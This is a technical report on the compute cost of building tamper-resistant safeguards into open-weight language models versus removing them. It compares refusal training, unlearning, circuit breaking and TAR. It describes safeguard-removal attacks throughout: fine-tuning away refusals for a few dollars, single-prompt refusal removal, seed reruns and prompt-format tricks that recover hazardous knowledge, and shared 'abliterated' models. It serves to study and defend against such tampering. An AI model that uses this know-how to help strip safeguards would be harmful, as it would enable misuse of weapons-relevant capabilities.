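# What tamper-resistant safeguards cost to build and what they cost to undo

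## How defender and attacker compute are counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers who publish the weights, instead of keeping them on their own servers and selling access, let outsiders study and adapt the model but lose control of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can reliably recall copies already in circulation, and that users can easily disable any filter outside the model.

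A developer who worries about misuse has to build the protection into the weights. A safeguard here is a property that the developer trains into a model so that it either refuses to give harmful help or lacks the knowledge to give it.

Further training can remove what earlier training put into a model. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model predicts missing pieces of an enormous body of text, and after each round an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and it requires neither the developer's permission nor the original data. Refusal is a pattern in the parameters like any other, so fine-tuning on examples of compliance can remove it. Missing knowledge usually takes longer to restore because the examples have to supply it, but the model can still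 learn from new text. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a defense can at best make this "sufficiently onerous".

Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or internal activations, and tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands before it fails. The idea of measuring this by the resources an attacker needs goes back to Peter Henderson and colleagues. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), they proposed that adapting a model to a harmful task should take so much compute, data and skilled labor that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They defined a measure of how much more an attacker needs to reach a set level of performance, counted in computation, training steps, settings searched or time. Their experiments, on the very small language model BERT-tiny, covered only the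 amount of data needed.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) present TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took, since with that much compute the attacker could train a model without the safeguard. They don't define "significant" numerically. They give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit, but how much compute that is depends on the size of each step.

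### From steps to dollars

A token is the unit of text a model reads, typically a word or part of one; in a protein model it is usually a single amino acid. A batch is the group of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters, and a step is one such update. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication. Fine-tuning runs are large enough to measure in exaFLOPs, each equal to 10^18 FLOPs. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip developers use to train models.

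The formula that connects these units comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C = 6ND, where D = B × S

Here C is the compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about four.

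The formula is an approximation. It omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. Researchers also disagree about what N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. Neither issue matters much when two amounts of compute differ by a factor of ten or more, as they often do here.

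An example shows the conversion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, pretrained protein models without viral proteins and then measured how much fine-tuning restored the missing ability. Each of their fine-tuning steps used 262,144 tokens. Take 3,000 steps on their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters:

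- Tokens: 3,000 × 262,144 = 786 million.
- FLOPs: 6 × 3 billion × 786 million = 1.4 × 10^19, or 14 exaFLOPs.
- GPU-hours: an H100 processor can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision. At 34% of that peak it gets through 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour, so the run takes 11.7 hours.
- Dollars: at $4 an hour, $47.

This is the author's own arithmetic, using the batch size, utilization and price that Maiwald and colleagues give. The result matches the lower end of their published range for this model, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs or $47 to $79. The dollar figure is the least certain of the four because it depends on utilization and rental prices. Maiwald and colleagues chose 34% utilization as a cautious value and cite measurements of 38% to 43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3; at 43% the same run would cost about $37 (author's own arithmetic). Rental prices also change over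 time. A run's FLOP count doesn't depend on either, so FLOPs are the better unit for comparing papers from different years.

Steps are a poor unit for that purpose. The table compares the protein run with two attacks on language models: a standard test attack from Tamirisa and colleagues, and an attack by O'Brien and colleagues on a model they had pretrained on filtered data. For the second attack, the table uses the step and token counts that Maiwald and colleagues quote.

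| Attack | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Parameters | ExaFLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, test attack | 500 | 16,384 | 8.2 million | 8 billion | 0.39 | $1.30 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered language model | 10,000 | 30,500 | 305 million | 6.9 billion | 12.6 | $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtered protein model | 3,000 | 262,144 | 786 million | 3 billion | 14.2 | $47 |

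This report's author calculated the last two columns from C = 6ND, assuming 34% utilization and $4 per H100-hour. For the first row, the author also assumed batches of 64 sequences with 256 tokens each, the length that Tamirisa and colleagues give for some of their biology data. The second row can be checked against actual machine time, since Maiwald and colleagues put one such run at close to 10 hours on a newer H200 processor, or about $50.

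The 10,000-step attack took slightly less compute than the 3,000-step one. A step on the protein model took six times as much compute as a step in the TAR test, although the protein model is less than half the size. Attacks with the same number of steps can also differ in compute within one paper. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 500-step attacks with batches of 32, 64 and 128 sequences, and at equal sequence length the largest of these uses four times as much compute as the smallest. Calculating an attack's compute from its step count also requires the batch size, the sequence length and the model size.

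### Ratio, fraction and return

Two quantities underlie the comparisons between defenses. Defender compute is the extra computation that the developer spends to install a safeguard. Recovery compute is the computation of the cheapest known attack that brings the suppressed behavior or capability back to a stated level. Three measures follow from them:

- compute ratio = defender compute ÷ recovery compute
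- recovery fraction = recovery compute ÷ compute to pretrain the same model from scratch
- marginal return = percentage rise in recovery compute for a 1% rise in defender compute

A high compute ratio is bad news for the developer, because it means that the attacker pays less than the defender did.

The recovery fraction quantifies the assumption that Tamirisa and colleagues make about their attacker. When the attacker fine-tunes all the parameters of the same model, 6N cancels out and the fraction is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained on about 315 billion tokens, so recovery after 3,000 to 5,000 steps took 0.25% to 0.42% of pretraining compute (author's arithmetic). The 500-step TAR test used 8.2 million tokens, which would be 0.0026% of even a pretraining run of only 315 billion tokens. An attacker could use a hundred times as many tokens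 and still be far below a significant fraction, on any ordinary reading of the word.

The marginal return is about change rather than level. To estimate it, a researcher needs the same defense at two levels of spending, D1 and D2, and the recovery compute for each, R1 and R2:

marginal return ≈ ln(R2/R1) ÷ ln(D2/D1)

In an example with invented numbers, a developer increases the compute used to build a safeguard from 100 to 200 exaFLOPs, and the minimum compute needed to break it rises from 10 to 15 exaFLOPs. The marginal return is 0.58. The attacker needs more compute, but the developer's relative position is worse because the ratio of developer to attacker compute has risen from 10 to about 13. Extra developer compute lowers this ratio only where the marginal return is above 1.

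Published work rarely includes the data needed for this calculation. Tamirisa and colleagues come close. They lengthened the simulated attacks in their training from 8 steps to 64, found that the safeguard held longer, and concluded that a developer can use more compute to gain robustness. This suggests that the extra compute has some return, but measuring it requires knowing how much compute an attacker needed to undo the safeguard at each setting.

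### The extra cost and the whole bill

Counting pretraining as part of a safeguard can raise the defender's compute by a factor of a hundred. Casper and colleagues report that the data filter of O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% of the compute of the training run that followed. That figure is for a language model, but if filtering had taken exactly 1% for the 3-billion-parameter protein model, which is assumed here for illustration, it would have used 57 of the roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs that pretraining took. Recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. For the same model and attack, the ratio of defender to attacker compute is therefore between 2.4 and 4 if only the filter is counted, and between 240 and 400 if the whole pretraining run is counted. The filter estimate and both ratios are the author's own calculations.

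Defender compute here excludes pretraining, which is reported separately, because the relevant figure for a developer who was going to pretrain the model anyway is the compute the safeguard adds. Pretraining is also excluded for methods that start from a finished model. Tamirisa and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it would be odd to count Meta's pretraining compute as part of their safeguard.

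All of the pretraining compute counts toward the safeguard when the safeguard forces a new pretraining run. A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data, for example, can only apply data filtering by training a new one. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that the filtering did not work, and may then have to train again from the beginning. The compute for that second run counts toward the safeguard too.

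### What an attack result proves

Defenders often report that a safeguard "resisted N steps", but this result covers only the attacks they tried. Recovery compute depends on the attack that needs the least compute, which may be one they did not try.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time for one specified attack as the number of updates until the model's expected error on the attacker's examples falls to a chosen threshold. For a family of attacks, recovery time is that of the fastest member, so a guarantee against one attack may be true without establishing much about the family. The paper adds that a guarantee about compute must separately count whatever the attacker uses on preparation before the first update. In its tests on the models of O'Brien and colleagues, preparation that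 took little compute erased the measured advantage of the filtered model over the unfiltered one.

Repeating an attack with a different random seed can be enough to break a safeguard. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three 1,000-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported as failures or partial successes in the TAR paper. They ran each attack five times with the same code and settings, changing only the seed, which determines the order of the training examples. In the original tests, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was near chance after two of the attacks and around 45% after the third. In the reruns, the best of the five runs passed 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues then traced the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden their seeds,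 so their tests had reused example orders from training. After the correction, their safeguard held consistently for 500 steps but unpredictably at 1,000.

Qi and colleagues compare a proper claim about a safeguard to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools. Attackers can use a wide range of other tools on open-weight models. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attacks with minimal compute and no fine-tuning raised success rates against these models' defenses from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

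A successful attack is stronger evidence because it sets a firm upper limit on the compute needed for recovery. If someone restores a capability with 14 exaFLOPs, recovery takes at most 14 exaFLOPs, and later work can only lower that figure. A published recovery fraction is therefore an upper limit and a published compute ratio is a lower limit, since an attack that used less compute would lower the fraction and raise the ratio.

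Tamirisa and colleagues report their biology results as a mean over 26 attacks, which shows how well a typical attack works. The maximum is a better measure of what an attacker can achieve by trying several attacks and keeping the best result.

### When a capability counts as restored

Measuring recovery compute requires a recovery threshold, the score at which a capability counts as restored. The cleanest threshold is the score of a twin, a second model with the same architecture and training but no safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained such twins, and they count a filtered model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it equals or beats its twin. They scored most models every 500 steps, and their largest model less often, so they know only that recovery happened between two checkpoints, which is why the estimate is a range of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. A different attack might need less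 than 14.

The threshold also depends on the task. The same 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to match its twin at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, but only 4.8 to 7.1 to match it at predicting the effects of mutations.

The usual benchmark for language models is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 4,157 questions in one version and 3,668 in the one that Tamirisa and colleagues used. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, lies next to it or forms a component of it, but not the dangerous information itself. The reasoning is that a model without the surrounding expertise probably lacks the hazardous part too.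 Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

A protected model's score after an attack should also be compared with the undefended model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues report that undefended Llama-3-8B scores 70.5% in biology, 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in cybersecurity. An attack that raises a protected model from chance to 40% therefore closes about a third of the gap between chance and the undefended score in biology, and about two thirds in chemistry (this report's calculation).

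A low score can also result from how the tester asks the questions. Qi and colleagues put the WMDP biology questions to an early TAR model in the chat format that its base model normally uses, and read the answers from its full replies. Accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% without any tampering, so part of the supposedly missing knowledge could be recovered with essentially no compute.

### Costs outside the compute count

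Compute is the easiest to count of the three costs that Henderson and colleagues wanted to raise, but it may not be the largest. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the work of finding and preparing suitable training data. They think this is reasonable for proteins, where most of the relevant data is public, but say it may not be elsewhere. Tamirisa and colleagues used a private collection of text for their chemistry tests, so an outsider would have to assemble their own. The count also leaves out expertise, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may not currently know how to fine-tune a language model.

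Failed attempts also use compute, which is easy to overlook. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, the attacker will need five runs on average. For the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated, five runs would take about 3.9 exaFLOPs, or $13 (author's own arithmetic, assuming batches of 64 sequences of 256 tokens each and the same utilization and price as before). Finding an attack that works at all can take more compute than that, and papers seldom report how much was used.

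Because of these omissions, published figures understate the resources the first person needs to carry out an attack. The figures may be too high for everyone who follows. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and anyone who downloads one of these does not need to repeat the fine-tuning.

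## Refusal training and unlearning in released models

Most open-weight models get their safeguards from a short round of training after pretraining, the method that takes the least compute. Where published figures allow a calculation, removing these safeguards takes even less compute, so the ratio of installation compute to removal compute is well above one. If the ratio were close to one, the method might still be worthwhile for the developer.

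Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes it on such requests paired with refusals, or gives it pairs of answers and rewards the one that human raters prefer. The model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining about the subjects of those requests.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself. LLMU (large language model unlearning) reverses ordinary training on hazardous text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and uses normal training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. It pushes the activations for hazardous text toward random values and keeps those for ordinary text close to their original values.

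Circuit breaking, or representation rerouting, also changes activations, but it aims to interrupt harmful answers. It trains the model until the activations for harmful requests are orthogonal (unrelated) to those in the original model, which makes it hard for the model to produce a coherent harmful reply.

### What unlearning costs

Tamirisa and colleagues applied LLMU and RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare them with TAR. LLMU took 600 steps with a batch of 64 sequences, and RMU took 250 steps. If each sequence had 256 tokens, the LLMU run used about 0.47 exaFLOPs, or 23 minutes on one H100, which costs $1.60 (author's arithmetic, using the utilization and price from the previous section).

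Neither method did much damage to the rest of the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 67.3% for the undefended model on subjects unrelated to biology, 65.5% after LLMU and 65.8% after RMU. Both also brought WMDP accuracy close to chance. Then the researchers fine-tuned the protected models:

| WMDP subject | Method | Before attack | Mean after attacks | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
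| Biology | LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Chemistry | LLMU | 30.1% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 27.6% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 29.5% | 42.2% | 46.4% |

On average, the attacks recovered between 73% and 91% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed (author's own arithmetic). A determined attacker would do better, since the average includes two attacks per subject that fine-tuned the model only on text containing knowledge the developers wanted it to keep.

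These attacks ran for 500 steps, but LLMU failed much earlier. When Tamirisa and colleagues tracked one biology attack step by step, the model's prediction error on hazardous text fell in under 20 steps to the level at which WMDP accuracy recovers. At the batch size of 64 used in most of their attacks, 20 steps take 0.016 exaFLOPs, or 47 seconds on an H100, and cost about five cents. The compute ratio for LLMU is therefore at least 30 (author's own arithmetic). This ratio doesn't depend on sequence length, as long as installation and attack used the same one. It doubles if every LLMU step processed a full batch of ordinary text in addition to the hazardous one.

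Finding good settings for LLMU took more compute than the final run. Tamirisa and colleagues searched over four learning rates, two run lengths and two warm-up periods. Running all 16 combinations once would take 12,800 steps, or about 10 exaFLOPs, and would raise the ratio to 640 (author's arithmetic). A developer who copied the published settings could skip this search.

The evidence on RMU is weaker because the comparison doesn't include the step at which its protection failed. At equal batch sizes, the 500-step attacks imply a ratio of at least 0.5, so RMU's ratio could be close to one. If RMU failed as fast as LLMU did, its ratio would be 12.5 or more.

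### What refusals cost to remove

The price of stripping refusals from a large model fell sharply within about a year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 for under $200 of compute. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a single A100, an older processor than the H100, to remove the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50 and those of the 8-billion-parameter version in 5 minutes for under $0.50. Removing the smaller model's refusals on a free Google service took half an hour. Scores on exam-style benchmarks barely changed.

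Volkov attributes the fall in the compute needed to remove safeguards to better algorithms, and estimates that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This trend is a problem for developers because they cannot strengthen copies already in circulation, while attackers can use every method that researchers publish after release.

More recent studies emphasize how little data an attack needs. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned Llama-3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this would take 0.11 exaFLOPs and cost about 35 cents (this report's arithmetic, assuming ten passes and 500 tokens per example). They estimated dangerous capability by multiplying a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it answers, and found that the gap between models with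 safeguards intact and those with safeguards removed grows with model size. Refusals in larger models block access to more knowledge, so an attacker gains more by removing them.

*GRP-Obliteration* (Salem, 2026) found that training on a single prompt was enough to undo refusal training in the fifteen models it tested, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters and included members of the GPT-OSS, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek families. The models largely kept their usefulness on other tasks. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training rewards some of them. Training on one prompt can therefore take a lot of computation, so the result is better evidence of how much data an attacker needs than of how much compute.

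Circuit breaking improves on ordinary refusal training as long as nobody changes the weights. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, 14.7% of harmful prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.4% against a circuit-breaking version of the same model. They then fine-tuned both on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Averaged over five attack settings, the success rate rose to 72.5% for the original and 84.8% for the circuit-breaking version. Circuit breaking went from the strongest of the five safeguards tested to the weakest. Each attack made ten passes over the data, which would take 0.13 exaFLOPs and cost 43 cents if the conversations averaged 500 tokens (author's own arithmetic). Tamirisa and colleagues used a finished model from the developers of circuit breaking, so their comparison gives no installation cost to compare with the cost of the attack.

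*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes it unlikely that these researchers happened to pick weak targets. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. It counted an attack only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a broad knowledge test, which excludes attacks that leave a model compliant but useless. At least one attack worked on each model, including a circuit-breaking variant. Each model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether the model gives a harmful answer and how specific and convincing that answer is.

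### Is the compute ratio close to one?

The compute used for refusal training is hard to isolate because developers mix it into the general training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Volkov's attack takes five minutes on an A100, which is about 0.032 exaFLOPs, assuming 34% of a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 660,000 tokens, or roughly 1,300 examples of 500 tokens, takes the same amount of compute. A developer who uses more examples than this spends more compute on installing refusals than the attack uses to remove them.

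Real safety datasets can be much larger. Volkov mentions an early Anthropic collection of about 46,000 pairs of answers rated for harmlessness. One pass over a dataset of that size would take 2.2 exaFLOPs on the same model, which gives a ratio of about 70. All of these figures are Volkov's own arithmetic, and the last is an illustration, since it doesn't describe how Meta trained Llama 3. It also excludes the wages of raters. Volkov notes that Meta hires hundreds of people to assess answers, and their wages probably cost far more than the compute.

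The idea that cheap safeguards have a build-to-undo cost ratio near one is false for LLMU, very unlikely to hold for refusal training, and still open for RMU and circuit breaking. The ratio can fall below one if the attacker's search is also counted. Repeating the whole TamperBench search on an 8-billion-parameter model would take 360 attacks at 0.13 exaFLOPs each, for a total of 47 exaFLOPs and $155. That is a hundred times the compute used to install LLMU (author's own arithmetic). However, only an attacker who starts with no idea of what works would need to run the whole search.

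A ratio of one would offer little protection here. If removing LLMU took as much compute as installing it, the attacker would pay $1.60. Almost anyone who can rent a GPU can afford the attack, and a better ratio would not change that while both sides' costs are this low.

Attacks that need no training can defeat some defenses built to withstand fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attribute these failures to the harmful knowledge that the defenses leave in the model.

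### OpenAI's test with a large budget

All of these experiments test cheap ways to undo a safeguard. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI instead measured how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

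In one run, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and with light tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The team also trained for biology skills, using a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data, and for cybersecurity skills, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

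In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

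Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the human expert baseline of 20%. This suggests that the cheap attacks described above could have produced much of the same gain as the large budget, at least on tests where refusal had been the obstacle.

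The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The team blamed most failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which the model's earlier training was meant to fix.

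OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The comparison may even have overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because the team didn't give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning. But Wallace and colleagues warn that their datasets were small and that a better-equipped attacker could get more capability out of the model. They add that a series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

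The study's seven-figure budget describes a hypothetical attacker, and the main text doesn't give the steps, GPU-hours or dollars that OpenAI's own runs used. A million dollars would buy 250,000 H100-hours at $4 each, or about 300,000 exaFLOPs (author's own arithmetic), but OpenAI may have used a tenth of that or all of it. The team also didn't look for the smallest run that would remove the refusals. The study therefore provides no recovery compute figure for gpt-oss to use in a cost comparison, and a developer couldn't use the paper to budget for repeating the test.

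### Removed once, then shared

Volkov's attack produces an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. Within 20 days of Llama 3 70B's release, someone else had already published a high-quality version without refusals.

The interval was similar for a much newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model in August 2026, and a startup named Abliteration launched its own version at the end of that month, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). The company says it removed the built-in refusals but kept the model's reasoning and programming skills, and it advertises the version for offensive cybersecurity work, among other uses. It still blocks some content, including sexual material involving children.

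The startup takes its name from "abliterated", a common label for models whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights directly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the news site Transformer that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with this or a similar tag. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 models carrying the word "abliterated" in September. The counts use different criteria, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Neither gives the number of separate attacks, because one stripped model can reappear in several sizes, formats and further adaptations, and a tag doesn't prove that the removal worked.

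The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves. Downloading a model whose safeguards have already been removed takes much less of either. Stokel-Walker reported that by November Hugging Face had taken down one such model that its makers marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still available.

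## Adversarial training against simulated attacks

TAR (tampering attack resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model to keep doing badly on hazardous text after an attacker fine-tunes it. Ordinary unlearning trains only for how the model behaves before any such attack. In TAR, the developer repeatedly attacks their own model, measures how well each attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. Installing TAR once takes much more compute than LLMU or RMU, and about 100 times as much as one of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues tested it against.

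### How TAR works

TAR starts by installing an ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping. On hazardous text, it pushes each token's activations toward a fixed random vector assigned to that token, while normal training on harmless text preserves other abilities. Random Mapping is similar to RMU and no more resistant to tampering. Used alone, it cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 27.3%, close to chance, but the test attacks restored accuracy to an average of 61.6%.

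The adversarial training follows, and for hazardous knowledge it lasts 750 rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. For biology, the program picks one of six attack variants, which differ in their data and settings.
2. At several points during the attack, compute the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the attack is failing. This uses hazardous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
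3. Compute the retain loss on harmless text. It combines the model's prediction error with the distance its activations have drifted since the start of this stage.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and change them slightly, in the direction that reduces both losses.

The 64 attack steps are the inner loop and the 750 rounds are the outer loop. In symbols, the outer loop searches for weights θ that minimize

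λ_TR × (average of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, L_retain is the retain loss, and the two λ values are their weights. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_retain to 1 in every case. They set λ_TR to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry.

Each round ends with an approximation. The tamper-resistance loss depends on the attacked weights, which depend on the original weights through 64 steps of fine-tuning, and tracing that dependence exactly may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights. It computes the change that would reduce the loss at the attacked weights and applies that change to the original weights.

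The choice of loss mattered a lot. In their earlier method, Henderson and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large language model, the error was high only in the first few attack steps, so an attacker just had to keep going. TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest, at ln(128,256) = 11.76, when all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

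TAR also keeps computation manageable by running a single 64-step attack and treating each point along its path as the end of a shorter attack. Simulating attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps per round, about 32 times as many (author's own arithmetic). The shorter attacks are not independent, since they share a starting point and data. TAR also computes the tamper-resistance loss at only some of the points, for example at every fourth step.

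### What one installation costs

Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight A100 GPUs. The table gives estimates of the compute in passes, where one pass means running one batch forward and backward through the model.

| Part of the training | Passes per round | Passes in 750 rounds | ExaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack | 64 | 48,000 | 37.7 |
| Tamper-resistance loss | 16 | 12,000 | 9.4 |
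| Retain loss | 1.3 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Total | 81.3 | 61,000 | 48.0 |

These figures are the author's own calculations, which assume batches of 64 sequences of 256 tokens throughout and a tamper-resistance loss at every fourth step. The retain loss counts as 1.3 passes because it also needs a forward pass through the starting model for comparison. The figures exclude Random Mapping, which would add only 1% if it took 600 steps, as LLMU did.

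At 34% utilization, 48 exaFLOPs would take the eight A100s about 16 hours. The real run was probably slower, because the researchers had to move data between GPU and ordinary memory to make the training fit. On H100s at $4 an hour, the same compute would cost about $159.

A 500-step test attack takes 0.39 exaFLOPs of compute and costs $1.30. The simulated attacks alone took 96 times as much compute as one test attack, and the whole training took 122 times as much. Most of the 500-step attacks failed, so these multiples aren't yet the ratio of the compute needed to build the safeguard to the compute needed to undo it.

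The total also covers only one training run. Tamirisa and colleagues had to retrain their models after finding a problem in their data, and they added new simulated attacks when existing ones broke earlier versions. A developer who followed the published settings would avoid those extra runs.

### What the compute bought

The test attacks varied in data, batch size, learning rate and other settings. The researchers used 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, and ran each one three times.

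| WMDP subject | Before attack | Mean after attacks | Undefended model | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 28.1% | 35.2% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 28.4% | 27.1% | 47.8% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 23.6% | 28.6% | 46.4% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

In biology, the attacks recovered on average 17% of the accuracy that TAR had removed, compared with 77% for LLMU (author's calculation). In chemistry, they recovered none of the accuracy that TAR had removed. No earlier method in the comparison resisted the attacks nearly as well while leaving the model usable.

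Adversarial training substantially reduced general ability. The biology model lost 12.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Since guessing alone yields 25%, that is 30% of what the undefended model scored above chance. LLMU and RMU lowered the score by less than two points.

A developer can trade general knowledge for robustness without using more compute. With λ_TR at 1, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on WMDP after attacks. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered the post-attack WMDP score by 4.7 points and the general knowledge score by 7.8.

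Choosing better attacks to simulate also helped. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that trained on two kinds of text in turn, which raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But the simulated attacks were no longer than before, so the improvement came from simulating the right kind of attack, and developers can't retrain a model they have already released to resist attacks discovered later.

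The protected models can still be fine-tuned on some ordinary data. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points. But when a fine-tuning dataset contains text on the restricted subject, the model's general accuracy drops too. The developer loses nothing by this if the user is an attacker, but an innocent user would have to check their data for such text.

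### The refusal version

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals. In this version, the tamper-resistance loss is low when the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer. Training took 6,400 simulated attack steps (100 rounds of 64), followed by 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to make the model better at conversation.

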